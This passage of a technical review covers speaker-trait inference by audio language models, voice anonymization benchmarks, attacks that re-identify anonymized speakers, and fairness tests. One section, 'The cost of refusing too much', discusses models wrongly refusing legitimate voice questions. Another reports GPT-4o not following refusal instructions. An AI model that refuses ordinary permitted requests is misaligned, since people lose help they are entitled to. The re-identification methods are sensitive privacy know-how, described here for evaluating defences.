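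Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. To be wrong 88% of the time through systematic error, a model would have to distinguish the voices well and usually name the opposite gender, which is unlikely. It is more likely that many replies were neither refusals nor usable answers. For example, a reply that described a clear, mid-range voice without naming a gender would count as a wrong answer.

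We can estimate how many replies avoided the question without being recorded as refusals. If the model was right 95% of the time when it named a gender, as several other models were, then 4.26% correct means it named one in about 4.5% of replies. If it was only guessing, and so right about half the time, it named one in about 8.5%. These two cases put the unrecorded non-answers at 28% to 32% of all replies, and non-answers overall at 91% to 96%.

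Applying the same calculation to all eight attributes gives less uniform results. The last column assumes that the published examples include every category and that the categories are equally common.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Accuracy when it didn't refuse | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.26% | 63.44% | 11.7% | 50% |
| Age | 2.62% | 25.87% | 3.5% | 25% |
| Accent | 6.49% | 54.35% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
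| Education | 20.66% | 65.00% | 59.0% | 25% |
| Social stratum | 15.29% | 49.26% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Income | 0.05% | 94.17% | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| Health | 34.74% | 20.16% | 43.5% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.00% | 100.00% | – | 25% |

For education, the correction works in the opposite direction. The model refused 65% of these questions, and its overall accuracy was below chance. When it did answer, it was right 59.0% of the time, about as often as Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the benchmark's best model on education. Either the refusals hid an ability or the model answered only the easier cases, and telling which would require the individual replies.

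The refusals also fit poorly with OpenAI's 2024 rules, which say GPT-4o should refuse to guess socioeconomic status and answer cautiously about accent. This model refused 49.26% of questions about social stratum and 54.35% about accent. The mismatch may be partly because the judge classified very cautious answers as refusals, since its instructions gave "I cannot determine" as an example of a refusal.

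### What the headline figures include

Wang and colleagues report an average gender accuracy of 92.89% "across evaluated models", but this covers only the nine open-source models. The average for all 13 is 84.6%, because the closed models include GPT-4o-Audio, which scored 4.26%. The higher figure is still a fair summary of what the models can do, since the lower one is also affected by refusals.

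The study also reports that inference from audio beat random guessing by 46.4%. That matches the difference between 50% and the best gender score in the study, 96.44% by the model MERaLiON. The figure seems to describe one model on the easiest attribute, and results for the other seven attributes look very different.

| Attribute | Guessing | Average of nine open-source models | Best of 13 models | Models above guessing |
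|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.89% | 96.44% | 12 |
| Accent | 14.3% | 25.90% | 54.05% | 10 |
| Age | 25% | 30.51% | 50.32% | 7 |
| Weight | 25% | 25.02% | 43.77% | 6 |
| Income | 33.3% | 25.87% | 61.19% | 4 |
| Social stratum | 33.3% | 26.63% | 47.16% | 3 |
| Education | 25% | 14.52% | 58.25% | 1 |
| Health | 50% | 42.94% | 49.60% | 0 |

No model did better than chance on health, and only Qwen3-Omni-Flash did on education. Refusals explain some of these low scores but not all. Phi-4 refused 16.69% of the education questions and got 0.06% right, far below what guessing among four levels would give. Its replies were probably in a form that the judge couldn't match to a label. The benchmark gives good evidence that models disclose gender and fairly good evidence that they disclose accent. For social attributes, the evidence comes from only a few models.

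To check whether the words alone could explain those few results, the team ran a transcript control, giving the models only the text of each clip and taking the best score for each attribute. The scores fell well below those for audio and below random guessing. The team concludes that the leak came from the voice. But a model that knew nothing and picked a category anyway would score about as well as guessing, so scores far below that suggest that the models usually declined to choose. The control doesn't establish that the transcripts contained no clues. For example, a lecturer who mentions "my students" gives an obvious clue about education.

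The blind bias rate is a better check. MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio gave nearly the same mix of answers to empty recordings as to real ones. Yet MERaLiON scored second-best on income, at 51.74%. If its answers barely depended on the audio, then either one income category was more common than the team's description of the data as balanced implies, or the judge was lenient.

Other models' answers changed a great deal when they received a voice. The team interprets this as acoustic evidence correcting a bias, but the changed answers aren't necessarily right. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, one of the team's examples of such correction, scored 8.02% on social stratum, the lowest of all 13 models.

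The models may also have done well on social attributes because of their training data. The speakers were public figures whose lectures were online, so a model may have been trained on the lecture or a biography of the speaker. An empty recording can't reveal this, and neither can a transcript if the model declines to answer from it. Testing the same models on private individuals with documented incomes would reveal it, but such recordings are much harder to obtain.

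### Step-by-step reasoning and a privacy instruction

The team also asked models to describe the voice and reason from that description before answering. It reports that this raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 7.0% on education, 10.8% on income and 22.1% on accent, but lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7% and Qwen2.5-Omni's on weight by 23.5%. The team concludes that reasoning makes capable models a greater threat to privacy and confuses weaker ones.

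These changes fit the main results only if those results are scores with reasoning. If they were scores without reasoning, Kimi-Audio's 1.98% on income could not have dropped by 13.7 points. Subtracting the 22.1-point gain from Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 28.35% on accent gives 6.25% without reasoning, which roughly matches the reported 4.5-fold improvement. That starting score would be well below the 14.3% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may have come from naming an accent at all, and the rest from hearing the accent better.

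A simple defence, tested on six models, was to add a one-sentence instruction to respect privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive attributes.

| Attribute | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.76% | 99.93% |
| Education | 5.15% | 57.96% |
| Social stratum | 7.19% | 55.17% |
| Health | 15.03% | 43.73% |
| Weight | 17.09% | 37.68% |
| Age | 1.17% | 31.56% |
| Accent | 0.13% | 14.48% |
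| Gender | 0.86% | 0.87% |

The privacy sentence worked best on income, which most models could infer little about, and not at all on gender, which nearly all of them could infer. Models may treat gender as an ordinary observation and income as speculation, as many people would. The new instructions also changed the model's role. The original ones called it a forensic profiler and pressed it for its best inference, while the new ones called it a helpful assistant. Some of the extra refusals may come from this change, so the effect of the privacy sentence alone is unknown.

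### Profiles built from sound

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, studied the same risk six months earlier, with an eavesdropper in mind. They first asked four models plain questions about recordings from public datasets, and none refused. The table gives accuracy for two of the models.

| Attribute | Guessing | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-Audio, asked to explain | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
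|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 17.3% | 68.0% | 56.7% | 54.8% |
| Gender | 49.9% | 98.1% | 94.0% | 82.2% |
| Accent | 4.9% | 39.6% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Illness | 10.9% | 48.8% | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| "Personality" | 11.3% | 90.5% | 86.0% | 74.7% |

Asking for an explanation made most answers worse. Qwen2-Audio correctly identified one speaker as Scottish, but when asked to give reasons, it called the same speaker American and gave reasons for that answer. Longer instructions raised Gemini's accuracy on gender from 82.2% to 99.2% but lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 98.1% to 92.2%. Disclosure scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a low score under one prompt is weak evidence that the model is safe under another.

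The personality and illness labels need care. The researchers found no speech corpus with personality labels, so they used the acted emotions in RAVDESS, but an actor's angry sentence reveals nothing about the actor's character. The illness data combines three collections of patients' speech. One consists of interviews about psychological distress, so a model could infer illness from the patients' words rather than their voices.

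The main benchmark, AP², covers 12 attributes, including occupation, habits and marital status. One part contains 80 invented people. The researchers took voices from Common Voice, assigned them further attributes at random, and added sounds that three experts had chosen to suggest those attributes. This protects real people's privacy, but a correct answer about an invented person's income shows only that the model's answer matches the experts' view of what wealth sounds like.

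The other part uses 40 characters from six American television dramas, with at least 12 clips of each. All six dramas began after September 2024, when most of the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have read about the characters. HearSay lacks this safeguard. The weakness of using fictional characters is that writers and actors give them recognizable signs of class and occupation, which real people may not have.

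A system that combined an audio model with a stronger text model was 9.8 to 40.7 percentage points more accurate than audio models alone, so testing an audio model by itself may underestimate what someone could learn from a recording. The combined system was also 15.5 to 23.5 points more accurate than text models alone, which suggests that the sound contributed something beyond a written account of it. In this benchmark, though, the sound includes background noise as well as the voice.

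The researchers also tested two defences. One gave the model deliberately wrong information to make it harder to connect sounds with attributes. The other added noise resembling the sounds it was meant to hide. Both significantly reduced accuracy. An eavesdropper using their own model would choose what information to give it, so only the noise would help against them, and only if it were added before the recording leaked. Anonymizing the voice, or transcribing a call and deleting the audio, would also help only if done before the leak.

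In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this imbalance between well-developed attacks and few defences across the field. Several of them also worked on HearSay, so the survey is not independent confirmation.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every question would get a perfect refusal rate in HearSay and disclose nothing. It would also be useless to many people with good reasons to ask about a voice. Someone learning English may want to know whether her accent is becoming easier to understand. A transgender woman practising a higher voice may want an opinion on how it sounds. A deaf person reading captions may want to know that a colleague sounded irritated in a voice message, which a hearing listener would notice without asking.

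OpenAI has reported such refusals in the released GPT-4o, which failed on 17% of the identification requests it should have answered. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model might wrongly refuse to name the source of a famous quotation. HearSay can't measure wrongful refusals because it has no questions that it expects a model to answer. Under OpenAI's 2024 rule, however, refusing HearSay's accent questions would count as a fault.

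One argument for refusing is that a model usually can't tell whose voice is in a recording. A user who asks about "my accent" may have supplied a recording of a neighbour. A model can also do more harm than a clerk who forms an impression of one caller, because a company can use it to judge every caller it has recorded. Wrong answers do harm too, since a customer whom a model wrongly labels as poor may get worse service.

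Users lose more from a refusal when the model could have answered well. For health, education and income, most of HearSay's models did no better than guessing, so users lose almost nothing when a model refuses, and speakers are spared a false label. Identifying a private person by voice has few innocent uses that a user couldn't meet by other means, and it could do serious harm, so the case for refusing is strong there too. Models can often detect accent and tone, however, and many users have an ordinary reason to ask about them. Refusing also protects the speaker less than it seems to, because anyone determined to know can ask an open model that doesn't refuse. For these two traits, a cautious answer is the better default, provided the model is accurate enough for its answer to be useful.

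Testers could measure both errors by following OpenAI's approach to identification, with one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. They would also need to record whether each reply was a refusal, a correct answer, a wrong answer or an evasion. Readers could then see how often a model named a speaker's gender, without having to infer it from 4.26% and 63.44%.

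## Removing speaker traits from speech and testing the removal

Even if a model refuses to guess a speaker's age, the recording still contains clues to it, and anyone with a copy can run a different model on it. Removing the clues would protect the speaker from every model. Developers can change the recording, change the vectors a model computes from it, or give the language model only text. Each method also discards something useful, and a removal that seems complete in one test can fail when the tester knows how it works.

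### Changing the voice in the recording

Voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like someone else. A typical system extracts the speech sounds, the pitch curve and a speaker embedding. It replaces the embedding with that of an artificial or randomly chosen voice, called a pseudo-speaker, and synthesizes new audio from these parts. The refund caller would still complain about her cracked kettle, with the same pauses and nearly the same intonation, but in a different voice.

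Since 2020, researchers have compared systems that hide a speaker's identity in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition held every two years. The organisers measure privacy by the equal error rate of an attacker who tries to match altered recordings to their speakers. A higher rate means better privacy, and 50% means the attacker is guessing. To check how well the words and emotion survive, the organisers also measure a transcription program's word error rate and an emotion classifier's unweighted average recall. With four emotions, guessing gives a recall of 25%.

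The organisers also publish baseline systems for entrants to beat. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, give these results for English:

| System | Method | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original speech | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
| B2 | Shifts the resonances of the voice by a fixed formula | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
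| B3 | Transcribes into speech sounds, varies their pitch and loudness at random, and resynthesizes them in an artificial voice | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
| B4 | Converts speech to content codes, from which a language model generates audio in another voice | 14.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| B5 | Forces the speech sounds into a limited set of vectors, keeps the pitch, and resynthesizes both in another voice | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% |

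B2 barely protects speakers, and the other three lose about half or more of the emotion recall above chance. Entrants to the 2024 challenge did better, though none of the 36 systems from 13 teams was best on all three measures (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*). The most private entry transcribed the speech with Whisper and had a synthesizer read the transcript. It raised the equal error rate from 4.6% to 49.5% and kept the word error rate at 3.75%, but emotion recall fell from 71% to 30.6%. Another entry kept recall at 61%, with an equal error rate of 34.5%.

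### Attackers who know the defence

These scores depend on what the attacker knows. An "ignorant" attacker compares the anonymized recording with ordinary recordings of the target. A "lazy-informed" attacker runs the target's known recordings through the same anonymizer but uses a verification model trained on ordinary speech. A "semi-informed" attacker also retrains that model on anonymized speech. By training on many clips of each person in different borrowed voices, the model learns to rely on traits the anonymizer does not remove, such as rhythm, intonation and accent.

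The official scores use the semi-informed attacker, but attackers with the same knowledge can vary in strength. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, a 2025 competition to break systems from the 2024 round, the best attackers cut the equal error rate by 25–44% relative to the organisers' own attack, which would lower a score of 40% to between 22% and 30%. For 2026, the organisers trained their attacker on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech before adapting it to each system. In 2024, four of the six baselines scored above 20%, and two of those scored above 30%. Four baselines remain, and only B5 scores above 20% against the new attacker. The 2026 test also adds pairs of speakers of different genders. *LiveAnon* (2026), which describes an anonymizer for live speech, reports the two years' scores separately because they are not directly comparable.

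An equal error rate depends on both the anonymizer and the attacker used to test it. A low rate shows that speakers can still be recognized, but a high rate may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

### What the equal error rate hides

An attacker does not need to recognize everyone. Suppose an attack recognizes 20% of speakers with certainty and can only guess about the rest. If it accepts a share *x* of the pairs that come from different speakers, it misses 0.8 × (1 − *x*) of the pairs that come from the same speaker. The two error rates are equal when

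0.8 × (1 − *x*) = *x*, so *x* = 0.44

An anonymization system can leave one speaker in five with no protection and still have an equal error rate of 44%, which looks close to complete protection. An attack that does slightly better than guessing for every speaker, and is never certain about any of them, could have the same rate.

Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, found a gap of this kind when they attacked B5. The attacker had 30 anonymized clips of each target and a verification model adapted to anonymized speech. The attacker scored each new clip by comparing it with either the average of the 30 embeddings or the closest of the 30.

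| Attack on B5 | Equal error rate | Same-speaker pairs recognized, with 1 false match per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the average | 36.3% | 0.18% |
| Compare with the closest clip | 35.1% | 18.83% |

The test had 50,000 pairs of each type. At this strict threshold, each attack made about five false matches, but averaging found about 90 true ones and the closest-clip method about 9,400. Averaging dilutes a single very close match, which the closest-clip method preserves. The equal error rate does not reflect this difference because it is measured at a threshold where more than a third of the attack's decisions are wrong, and an attacker who wanted to be sure of a name would not use that threshold.

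A match multiplies the odds that two clips share a speaker by the true-match rate divided by the false-match rate. Here that ratio is 18 for averaging and 1,883 for the closest clip. If the speaker is equally likely to be any of 1,000 people, a match with one of them raises that person's probability from 0.1% to about 2% with averaging and 65% with the closest clip. *VoxGuard* expresses the worst case as a privacy loss, ε, roughly the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio.

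Both attacks were tested on the same anonymizer, but two anonymizers with equal scores could differ in the same way. One 2024 entry processed each clip with either the Whisper system or a much weaker voice converter, chosen at random. Its equal error rate was 41.3%, an average that could hide many easily recognized clips. With 200 clips of each target, the closest-clip attack recognized 52.8% of same-speaker pairs at the strict threshold, though some of that success could have come from matching clips recorded in the same session.

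*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) proposes an alternative metric that uses no thresholds. It measures how much information the features themselves disclose, on average and in the worst case. On systems from the 2024 challenge, it revealed leaks that the equal error rate had missed.

### Traits that survive

B5 replaces the speaker embedding but keeps the pitch curve and much of the pronunciation, because the synthesizer cannot rebuild the sentence without them. Pitch carries information about gender, and pronunciation about accent. Tsaprazlis's team first tried to match traits in the anonymized speech by measuring the similarity of embeddings, which gave close to random results. The team then trained simple classifiers on the same sort of embeddings and reports that they separated gender and three broad accent groups almost perfectly, so the similarity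 test alone would have wrongly suggested that the traits were gone.

The study gives no accuracy figures for this result. The team also chose replacement voices with particular attributes, so in some cases the classifiers may have detected the pseudo-speaker's gender rather than the original speaker's. The result is good evidence that the similarity test was too weak, but less certain evidence of how much of the original speaker's gender or accent B5 preserves.

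*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Ur Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) reports very different results on B5 for classifiers trained only on ordinary speech, which identified gender correctly 53% of the time and accent 49%. Accuracy was probably low because the classifiers had not been trained on anonymized speech, so a low score from such an attacker is weak evidence that a trait is missing.

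Counting how many of an anonymizer's output voices have each trait is no better as a test. *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) points out that the overall mix of traits can stay the same while each speaker's trait remains predictable. If a system turned every woman's voice into a man's and vice versa, the totals might not change, but an attacker who knew the rule would recover everyone's original gender.

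### How a few guesses single someone out

Traits can also identify a speaker without any comparison of voices. Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers, half of them women, a fifth over sixty, and 2% with a Scottish accent. If these traits are independent, the number of Scottish women over sixty is

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 200

If the clerk also knows that the caller is one of the 500 people who bought that kettle, the same calculation gives 500 × 0.002 = 1. The three traits guessed from her voice are then enough to find her order, even though many customers share each one.

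Ur Rahman and colleagues tested whether errors in guessed traits protect people, using 72 celebrities from VoxCeleb2. They labelled each person's gender, age band, accent (using nationality as a substitute) and profession, then trained classifiers to guess all four from speaker embeddings. With several recordings per person, the guesses were right 99% of the time for gender, 83% for age, 75% for accent and 60% for profession.

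The team then counted how many people shared each combination of labels. This number is called *k*, and a person with *k* = 1 is unique.

| | True attributes | Guessed attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (*k* = 1) | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| Fewer than five people with the profile | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| Fewer than ten people with the profile | 72.2% | 80.6% |

The errors made five fewer people unique, but they broke up some of the larger groups, so more people ended up in groups too small to keep them anonymous. Seventy-two people is a very small crowd, and far fewer would be unique among 100,000. The arithmetic in the kettle example is a better guide to large crowds, where the risk depends on what else the attacker knows.

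In a further test, an attacker guessed a speaker's profile from one recording and looked for the same profile among the 72 people. The attacker named the right person 33% of the time when the reference profiles were also guesses and 28% of the time when they were the true profiles, against 1.4% for a random choice. Guessed profiles worked better because the classifiers tended to repeat their mistakes. If a classifier always labels a Glaswegian woman as Irish, that label still links her calls to one another. Ur Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson (2026) conclude in a short position paper, *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?*, that privacy tests should measure how consistent guesses are as well as how accurate.

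Anonymizing the single recording reduced the attacker's success to between 18% and 29% when the reference profiles were guesses. Some of the results against true profiles can't be right. Matching a true profile requires all four guesses to be correct, so the attack can't succeed more often than any one guess is correct. On B5's output the age guess was correct only 36% of the time, but the published error rate implies the attack succeeded 42% of the time. The figure for B3 has the same problem.

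### Removing a trait from a model's vectors

Companies that store or process vectors instead of recordings can try to remove the trait there. Adversarial training does this with two networks. One classifier tries to recognize the speaker from the vectors, and the encoder learns to do its own task while making that classifier fail:

encoder's loss = task loss − *λ* × speaker classifier's loss

A larger *λ* gives more weight to hiding the speaker and less to the task. *An Attribute-Aligned Strategy for Learning Speech Representation* (2021) describes this method and proposes a more flexible one, which arranges the vector so that different parts hold different attributes. A developer can then mask the part that holds identity when recognizing emotion, or the part that holds emotion when verifying a speaker.

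A simpler method leaves the encoder unchanged and deletes a direction from its vectors, using the same operation that Mohamed's team used on speaker directions. To hide gender, the developer deletes the direction that runs from the average of the men's vectors to the average of the women's. The two groups then have the same average, so a linear probe trained in the ordinary way will predict gender no better with the vectors than without them. A multilayer probe might still use them to predict gender. For example, along some other direction, the men's values might cluster around 0 while the women's are near either −2 or +2. Both groups average 0, but a multilayer probe can learn to separate them by their distance from 0.

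*Hiding speaker's sex in speech using zero-evidence speaker representation* (2022) applies this kind of removal when generating new audio. It changes the features that a synthesizer uses, and the goal is speech that is no more likely to come from a man than from a woman. Hiding one trait preserves more of the voice than hiding the whole identity, but a clean separation is unlikely because Herron's team found that such traits overlap with identity.

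A fair test requires training a new classifier on vectors from the altered system and scoring it on new speakers. The classifier used during adversarial training is unsuitable because the encoder has learned to defeat it. The test should include multilayer probes as well as linear ones. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* defines the leak as the mutual information between the trait and the vectors. Any particular classifier recovers only part of this information, so a failed attack doesn't show that the leak is zero.

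### Leakage along the pipeline

In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) trained a classifier with a separate output for each attribute on representations from different stages between the audio and the language model. They then masked chosen attributes and measured the leakage again. Both the leakage and the success of the masking depended on the stage and the attribute. A developer who masks age successfully at the encoder therefore can't assume that the same method will hide emotion, or work at a later stage.

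In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured speaker identity in Moshi and SALM-Duplex, two systems that listen and speak at the same time, by training speaker verification attackers on the vectors inside each system's language model. The last column shows how similar in meaning the system's spoken replies were to reference replies, where higher is better.

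| System and encoder | Anonymized | Equal error rate, first layer | Last layer | All layers | Reply similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, audio codec | No | 7.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.48 |
| Moshi, audio codec | Recording | 42.5% | 35.2% | 36.9% | 0.38 |
| SALM-Duplex, audio codec | No | 7.5% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 0.29 |
| SALM-Duplex, audio codec | Encoder features | 43.8% | 40.1% | 41.0% | 0.20 |
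| SALM-Duplex, transcription | No | 24.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 0.50 |
| SALM-Duplex, transcription | Recording | 31.5% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 0.45 |

The codec encoders learn to reconstruct sound exactly, so they keep the voice. An encoder that starts from transcription training discards much of it, which already gives some protection. The most private version reached 41.0%, compared with 11.2% for the same design without anonymization, but its reply similarity was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary SALM-Duplex. Anonymizing the recording for the ordinary version protected identity less, at 34.6%, but lowered reply similarity by only 0.05.

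The attackers in this study did not retrain on anonymized speech, and the test recordings were read aloud, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The protection also weakened during conversations. For Moshi with anonymized recordings, the study's privacy score, on which 1 is best, fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over ten turns.

### Passing on only the words

The most thorough way to remove speaker traits is to transcribe the speech and give the language model only the text. A tester can check this by having many people say the same sentence and comparing the transcripts. If the transcripts are identical and the model receives nothing else, its replies can't depend on who spoke. The tester also needs to look for anything the transcriber passes on besides words, such as speaker labels, timings or confidence scores, since these can differ between voices.

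The words may still identify the speaker after the voice is anonymized. Miao's team tested an anonymizer that transcribes speech with Whisper and synthesizes the transcript without using the original pitch or timing. The attacker's equal error rate was about 46–47% in French, Spanish and German but 22.7% in English. The recordings were audiobooks, so clips from the same reader may share characters and vocabulary. The attacker may also have done better in English because it was trained on English data. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar pipeline to study the problem in LibriSpeech, another collection of English audiobooks, which supplies the challenge's main privacy test.

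*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* argues that developers should decide how much audio to pass on by the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule dating back to at least 1975. Under this principle, each part of a system gets only the access it needs, so a PDF reader should not be able to use the microphone. For speech, a developer first asks whether the task needs anything beyond the transcript, and if so, which features of the sound. A voice assistant that sets timers can work from text. A pronunciation tutor needs the speech sounds and intonation, but not the speaker's identity.

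The main objection to restricting the input is that training a model to refuse improper questions is simpler, but GPT-4o's refusals were unreliable in the paper's experiments. The researchers took recordings of 12 public figures, made after the model's training data ended, and removed clips that the model could identify from the transcript. With suitable instructions, GPT-4o refused at most 16.1% of the requests for any one person and named the right person between 11.5% and 100% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers told it to refuse to judge emotion in a workplace. It refused for 43.1% of 174 audio clips, but every time when it had only the transcript. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but restricting the input works without relying on the model to follow instructions.

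Some uses need the voice. On an emergency line, a transcript wouldn't show that a caller who says everything is fine is crying. *Just ASR + LLM?* (2024) found that earlier speech models outperformed transcribe-first systems on a benchmark covering emotion, accent, environment and age. But the dispatcher test by Bartelds and colleagues showed that a system with access to the sound may not act on it. Developers who ask for the voice on safety grounds should have to show that their system responds to it.

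A separate detector could instead add a note to the transcript, such as "caller is crying". That would suit captions for a deaf user, who may want the speaker's tone but doesn't need an estimated age. It would work less well for an emergency line, because nobody can list in advance every sound that might matter, such as a smoke alarm or a second voice in the room. Full audio is justified there, at least for the human dispatcher, with limits on how long the service keeps the recording and what else it can be used for.

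Sometimes recognizing the speaker protects privacy. In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a shared household smart speaker that could reveal one person's private schedule to another if it can't distinguish their voices. Recognizing speakers is compatible with least privilege, because a small verification program could check the voice and pass only the matching user's name to the language model, which would never receive the recording.

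A text-only design poses the greatest risk to people whose speech the transcriber handles badly, perhaps because of a stroke or an unfamiliar accent. If the transcript is wrong, the language model cannot recover the meaning from the recording, because it never receives one. Before choosing such a design, a developer needs to know how often the transcriber fails for each group of expected users.

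## Testing for unequal errors and unequal treatment

Speech models do worse for some speakers than for others, both in transcription and in other tasks. For example, software that guesses callers' ages may be right about most thirty-year-olds and wrong about most people over seventy. Testers look for these unequal errors by scoring the inferences separately for each group.

Unequal treatment is a different harm, which occurs when an inference from the speaker's voice, right or wrong, changes the system's answer. Suppose an assistant offers store credit to the woman with the cracked kettle, and a refund to a young man who makes the same request in the same words. Testers have to compare the answers, because the system may have identified both speakers' sex and age correctly, and an accuracy test would then show no errors.

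### Unequal errors

A shop that verifies callers by voice would normally use one threshold for everyone. *Fair-Gate* (2026) explains that this can produce unequal errors if the model has learned to rely on differences between the sexes, because men's and women's scores can then shift by different amounts. For example, at the shared threshold, impostors might pass as another woman 3% of the time and as another man 1% of the time. Both sexes could still have an equal error rate of 2%, because testers calculate that rate separately for each group, at the threshold where the group's false matches and false rejections are equally frequent. A fair test therefore also reports each group's false matches and false rejections at the threshold the product uses.

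In a 2013 evaluation of speaker recognition on mobile devices, the average error rate was 49% higher for women than for men, according to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022). Recent results are less one-sided. *InterBias-SV* (2026) measured equal error rates by sex for 12 models on Common Voice recordings. In clean audio, the average absolute gap between women and men was 0.86 percentage points. Nine models had higher error rates for one sex, and three had higher error rates for the other.

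With added noise or crosstalk, the average gap was between 1.22 and 4.93 points, but these tests had only 555 comparisons per sex, compared with 5,000 in the clean test. If the true error rate were 5% for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1 point in the noisy tests and 0.35 points in the clean one, so only the larger gaps in the noisy tests are good evidence of a difference.

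Emotion recognition has tended to work better on women's voices. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which emotion classifiers had a higher macro F1 for female speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, found a similar gap in two commercial systems. They had a speech synthesizer read the same sentences in several expressive styles, using 24 voices that varied in gender, age group and accent. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 identified the style correctly 71.4% of the time for female voices and 65.2% for male ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the figures were 73.0% and 67.9%. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, but the synthesizer may have made the female voices more expressive. In studies where listeners label the emotions, a gap may also reflect how they hear emotion in men and women.

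Age gaps can be very large, like the one Qwen showed between young and older speakers on Common Voice. *CO-VADA* also notes that speech systems make more errors on the voices of children and old people, and do much worse on speech affected by disorders such as dysarthria, a weakness of the muscles used in speaking. By contrast, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, found no significant difference in emotion recognition between teenagers and adults over 55, or between Danish and English. They had only 12 people in each age group, so they could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation.

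Some gender errors fall mainly on people whose words break a stereotype, such as a man talking about nurseries. The 90% error rate in *Voice or Stereotype?* was for OpenAI's gpt-audio, the worst of five systems. Error rates for the others varied by language. When words and voice clashed, Kimi-Audio made no gender errors in English or Spanish but got 55% of clips wrong in Mandarin. Gemini 2.5 was wrong 20% of the time in English, 55% in Spanish and 50% in Mandarin. Each figure comes from about 20 clips, so the ranking of languages is uncertain. Still, an English-only test would have missed Kimi-Audio's problem.

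### Transgender and non-binary speakers

Few speech collections include enough transgender speakers to measure how often classifiers misgender them. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers on gender and speech technology, 12 of them on automatic gender recognition. It argues that these systems assign a gender rather than recognize one, and that errors on transgender and non-binary people are predictable when the training data leaves them out.

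Most of the evidence is indirect. In a focus group described in *Exploring Gender Bias in AI for Personalized Medicine*, a transgender woman who had practised raising her pitch by more than an octave said that voice software still classed her as a boy. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024), Whisper transcribed men more accurately than speakers who identified as neither male nor female in three of five languages, and another model, Seamless, did so in four. The study calls this analysis exploratory because there were so few recordings.

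*TMASC* (Wong, 2026) collected questionnaires from 196 transmasculine people, 66 of whom also sent recordings. Average pitch was only weakly related to how masculine they considered their own voices. The pitch measurements also depended on the software. Praat, a common program, gave a median of 137.8 Hz for the group, while another, REAPER, gave 114 Hz. Praat's highest value was 489 Hz, against 185 Hz for REAPER, which suggests that some of Praat's readings were errors. A rule that sorted people by pitch could therefore classify the same speaker differently depending on the program.

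Listeners' impressions of gender can depend on who is listening. *Can acoustic measurements predict gender perception in the voice?* found that transgender and non-binary judges perceived gender in voices differently from cisgender judges and speech therapists. To measure misgendering, testers should therefore use each speaker's stated gender as the label and report errors for transgender speakers separately. If the true error rate were 20%, a test of 66 such speakers would usually measure it to within about ten points. That is precise enough to reveal a large gap from the 1% or 2% error rates that classifiers achieve on adult voices in general.

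### Same words, different voice

To test for unequal treatment, researchers keep the words fixed and change the voice, using either many readers or a synthesizer. They give the model each recording with the same instructions, which don't mention the speaker. They then compare the speaker groups on a measure such as the option chosen, the job suggested or a rating of the answer's helpfulness.

A test for bias has to measure an output that can vary. All five systems in *Voice or Stereotype?* reply in a fixed voice, so testing whether stereotyped words change how the reply sounds would find no bias in any of them. Bias appeared when the systems had to name the speaker's gender or choose a pronoun for a summary.

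The test also needs an estimate of ordinary variation, because a model can answer two versions of a recording differently even when the voice is the same. Shamsaie and Modarressi generated some recordings twice and subtracted the difference between the two answers. After this correction, changing the voice altered the replies about a fifth as much as changing the text (0.23 for gpt-realtime-2 and 0.19 for Gemini).

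### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

Suppose the shop tests its assistant with 100 refund calls in women's voices and 100 in men's, all with the same words.

| Offer | Women's voices | Men's voices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Replacement | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Store credit | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Between the women's and men's columns it is

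½ × (|50 − 70| + |20 − 20| + |30 − 10|) = 20 percentage points

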